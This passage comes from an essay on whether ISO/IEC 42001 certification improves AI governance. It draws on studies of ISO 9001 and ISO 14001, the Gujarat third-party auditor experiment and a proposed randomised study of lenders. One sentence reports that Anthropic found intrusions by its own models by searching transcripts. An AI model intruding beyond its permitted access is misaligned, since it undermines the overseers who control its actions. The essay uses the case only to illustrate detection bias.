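Companies with a programme fail almost a quarter less often, but only because more of them are large. A researcher who compared large companies with large ones and small with small would see no difference. Size is easy to measure, but researchers would find it much harder to adjust for how careful the managers are, which probably affects both whether a company seeks a certificate and how often it fails.

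The bias can also go the other way. A company may start a programme because it has just had a serious failure, or because it is about to use AI for riskier decisions. Its record would then look worse than that of a company with little to govern.

Counting creates a separate problem. If *N* is the number of incidents that happen and *d* is the share that the company discovers, the number it can report is:

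*N* × *d*

Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and discovers 30% of them, so it reports six. It then introduces weekly log reviews, which cut incidents to ten a year and raise the share it discovers to 80%, so it now reports eight. The company has halved its incidents, but anyone comparing its annual reports would think it had become worse.

Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching its transcripts. A laboratory that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, even if its models had done the same, so we can't reliably compare the two by counting disclosed failures.

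### Quality and environmental certificates

Researchers have had decades to study the older standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to examine how workers fared after their employers adopted ISO 9001.

Matching is meant to account for differences between companies that adopt a standard and those that don't. Levine and Toffel first estimated how likely each company was to adopt ISO 9001 in a given year, based on its characteristics. They included past injury costs among these characteristics to avoid comparing a company with an unusually safe record to a dangerous one. They then compared adopters with companies that had been about as likely to adopt but had not.

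Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

ISO 9001 concerns the quality of products and services, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising. Costs are also a noisy measure. They averaged about $8,000 a year in the data but reached almost $28 million, so a few severe accidents could hide a modest improvement. The business results are more impressive but harder to interpret. Certification may bring in customers, or managers who expect to grow may be more likely to get certified, and matching can't remove differences the researchers did not observe.

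In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied a standard more closely related to the outcome measured. Among more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others did. The result held after the researchers accounted for past emissions, earlier violations, and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek the certificate.

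This is the most encouraging evidence for management standards, because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, doesn't require a particular level of performance. But the emissions figures came from the facilities' own reports to the government. If certification changed how carefully a facility measured its pollution, the figures would reflect that change as well as any real improvement, as in the log-review example.

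An average can also hide companies that hold a certificate without following the standard's procedures. A 2007 study by Olivier Boiral of nine certified industrial organisations in Canada found that much of what they did under ISO 14001 was ceremonial, meant to demonstrate conformity to outsiders. In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared certified facilities with one another. Those that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental results than those that had done so superficially, but a customer can't tell which are which from the certificate alone.

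ISO/IEC 27001 should offer the closest comparison with AI, since it also covers software that companies keep changing. But research on the standard has mostly examined profits and share prices, and good evidence on breaches is scarce. Breach counts could also mislead, because a certified company may detect intruders that another company would miss.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A certificate can only separate careful companies from careless ones if auditors report what they find. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

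Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported, even though the existing rules looked strict. A factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, whereas properly measuring pollution at a typical textile plant cost about $800. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees, renew their certification every two years and audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify them for inaccurate reports.

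The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Plants under the usual system paid an average of about $480.
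- Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more. Fees ranged from $700 to $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had technicians repeat readings at some plants under the usual system. The table compares the auditors' results with the repeat measurements.

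| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Gap in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the usual system, auditors had favoured figures that would attract no attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but only 19% of the repeat measurements were. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of readings in that range, when the true share was 14%.

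Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

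The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. It depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the usual system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it by almost half. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to keep those readings, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling but jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that pay affected what auditors reported. This evidence is weaker than the random comparison because all the auditors under the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

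### What Gujarat implies for AI audits

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor known to be strict may lose clients to one known to be easy, even if nobody asks for a false report. Duflo and colleagues mention the same conflict of interest in ISO 14001 certification.

AWS's surveillance audit produced no findings, which could mean that its management system worked well or that the auditor was lenient. A repeat audit by an auditor AWS had not chosen would help distinguish the two. The second auditor could check different weeks of log reviews, interview other employees and compare the conclusions. If 20% of audits were repeated at random, an auditor who had overlooked serious faults at ten clients would have an 89% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated.

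The analogy with Gujarat has weaknesses because AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. Pollution auditors measured a quantity with a legal limit, so technicians could show that a reading was wrong. Much of an AI audit is judgement about whether a risk assessment is adequate or a nonconformity is minor, and two honest auditors may disagree. The AI system may also have changed by the time the second auditor arrives.

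The consequences of failing an audit also differ. The regulator in Gujarat could close a plant, and in the year before the experiment about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. That gave owners a reason to clean up once auditors reported truthfully. A company that fails an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may lose some sales, but it can usually keep running its AI systems.

No one has shown that ISO/IEC 42001 auditors misreport as often as Gujarat's did, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Accreditation bodies check the work of certification bodies, and a large certification body has a reputation to protect, which may discourage misreporting. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, and the factories, auditors and regulator all knew that the reports were unreliable. The experiment is a good reason to repeat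 some AI audits to find out whether they have the same problem.

Illinois could try this when its annual audits of large AI developers begin in 2028. Unlike a voluntary certificate, a legal requirement gives the state some power over who conducts the audits and who checks them.

### A study that could settle the question

Suppose 300 lenders that use AI to assess loan applications want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Researchers sort them into groups of three with similar size, customers, software and past error rates, then draw lots within each group to decide which lender seeks certification in the first, second and third years. Lenders still waiting serve as the comparison group. Every lender gets a chance to seek a certificate, which should make recruitment easier.

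The researchers should measure failures themselves rather than rely on the lenders' own incident reports. With senior managers' agreement but without warning the staff, they could submit invented applications that the software is known to misjudge and count how many errors each lender misses. Outside analysts could also re-examine a random sample of real rejections, without knowing which lenders were certified.

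| Errors missed per 100 invented applications | Before | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders certified in the first year | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Lenders still waiting | 41 | 36 | −5 |

In this example, certified lenders miss 12 fewer errors. But the waiting lenders also improve by five, perhaps because the software got better, so the estimated effect of certification is seven fewer missed errors per 100:

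(28 − 40) − (36 − 41) = −7

In the second year, the researchers should compare newly certified lenders only with those still waiting for certification. Lenders certified in the first year may still be improving, so including them in the comparison group could make certification look less effective than it is.

Testing lenders with invented loan applications also requires fewer organisations than comparing rates of serious incidents. If 5% of organisations have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate, a one-year study would need about 900 certified and 900 uncertified organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than either company's estimate of the number of certified organisations. Errors in loan decisions are much more common, so a study of 300 lenders could be informative.

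If lenders refused to draw lots, the researchers could use the dates on which the lenders sought certification. They would then have to match lenders as Levine and Toffel matched companies, and could not rule out that the first lenders to apply were already becoming more careful.

The study could also test the lesson from Gujarat. Half the lenders would choose their own auditor, and the researchers would assign and pay auditors for the rest. If both halves obtained certificates but only the second half caught more errors, how auditors are hired would matter more than the text of the standard.

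The researchers should also record what each lender does after certification, such as how often staff read the logs and how many faults they repair. Comparing certified lenders that start reading their logs with those that don't would give weaker evidence than the comparison based on drawing lots, because the two groups may differ in other ways. It could still show customers which records to ask for alongside the certificate.
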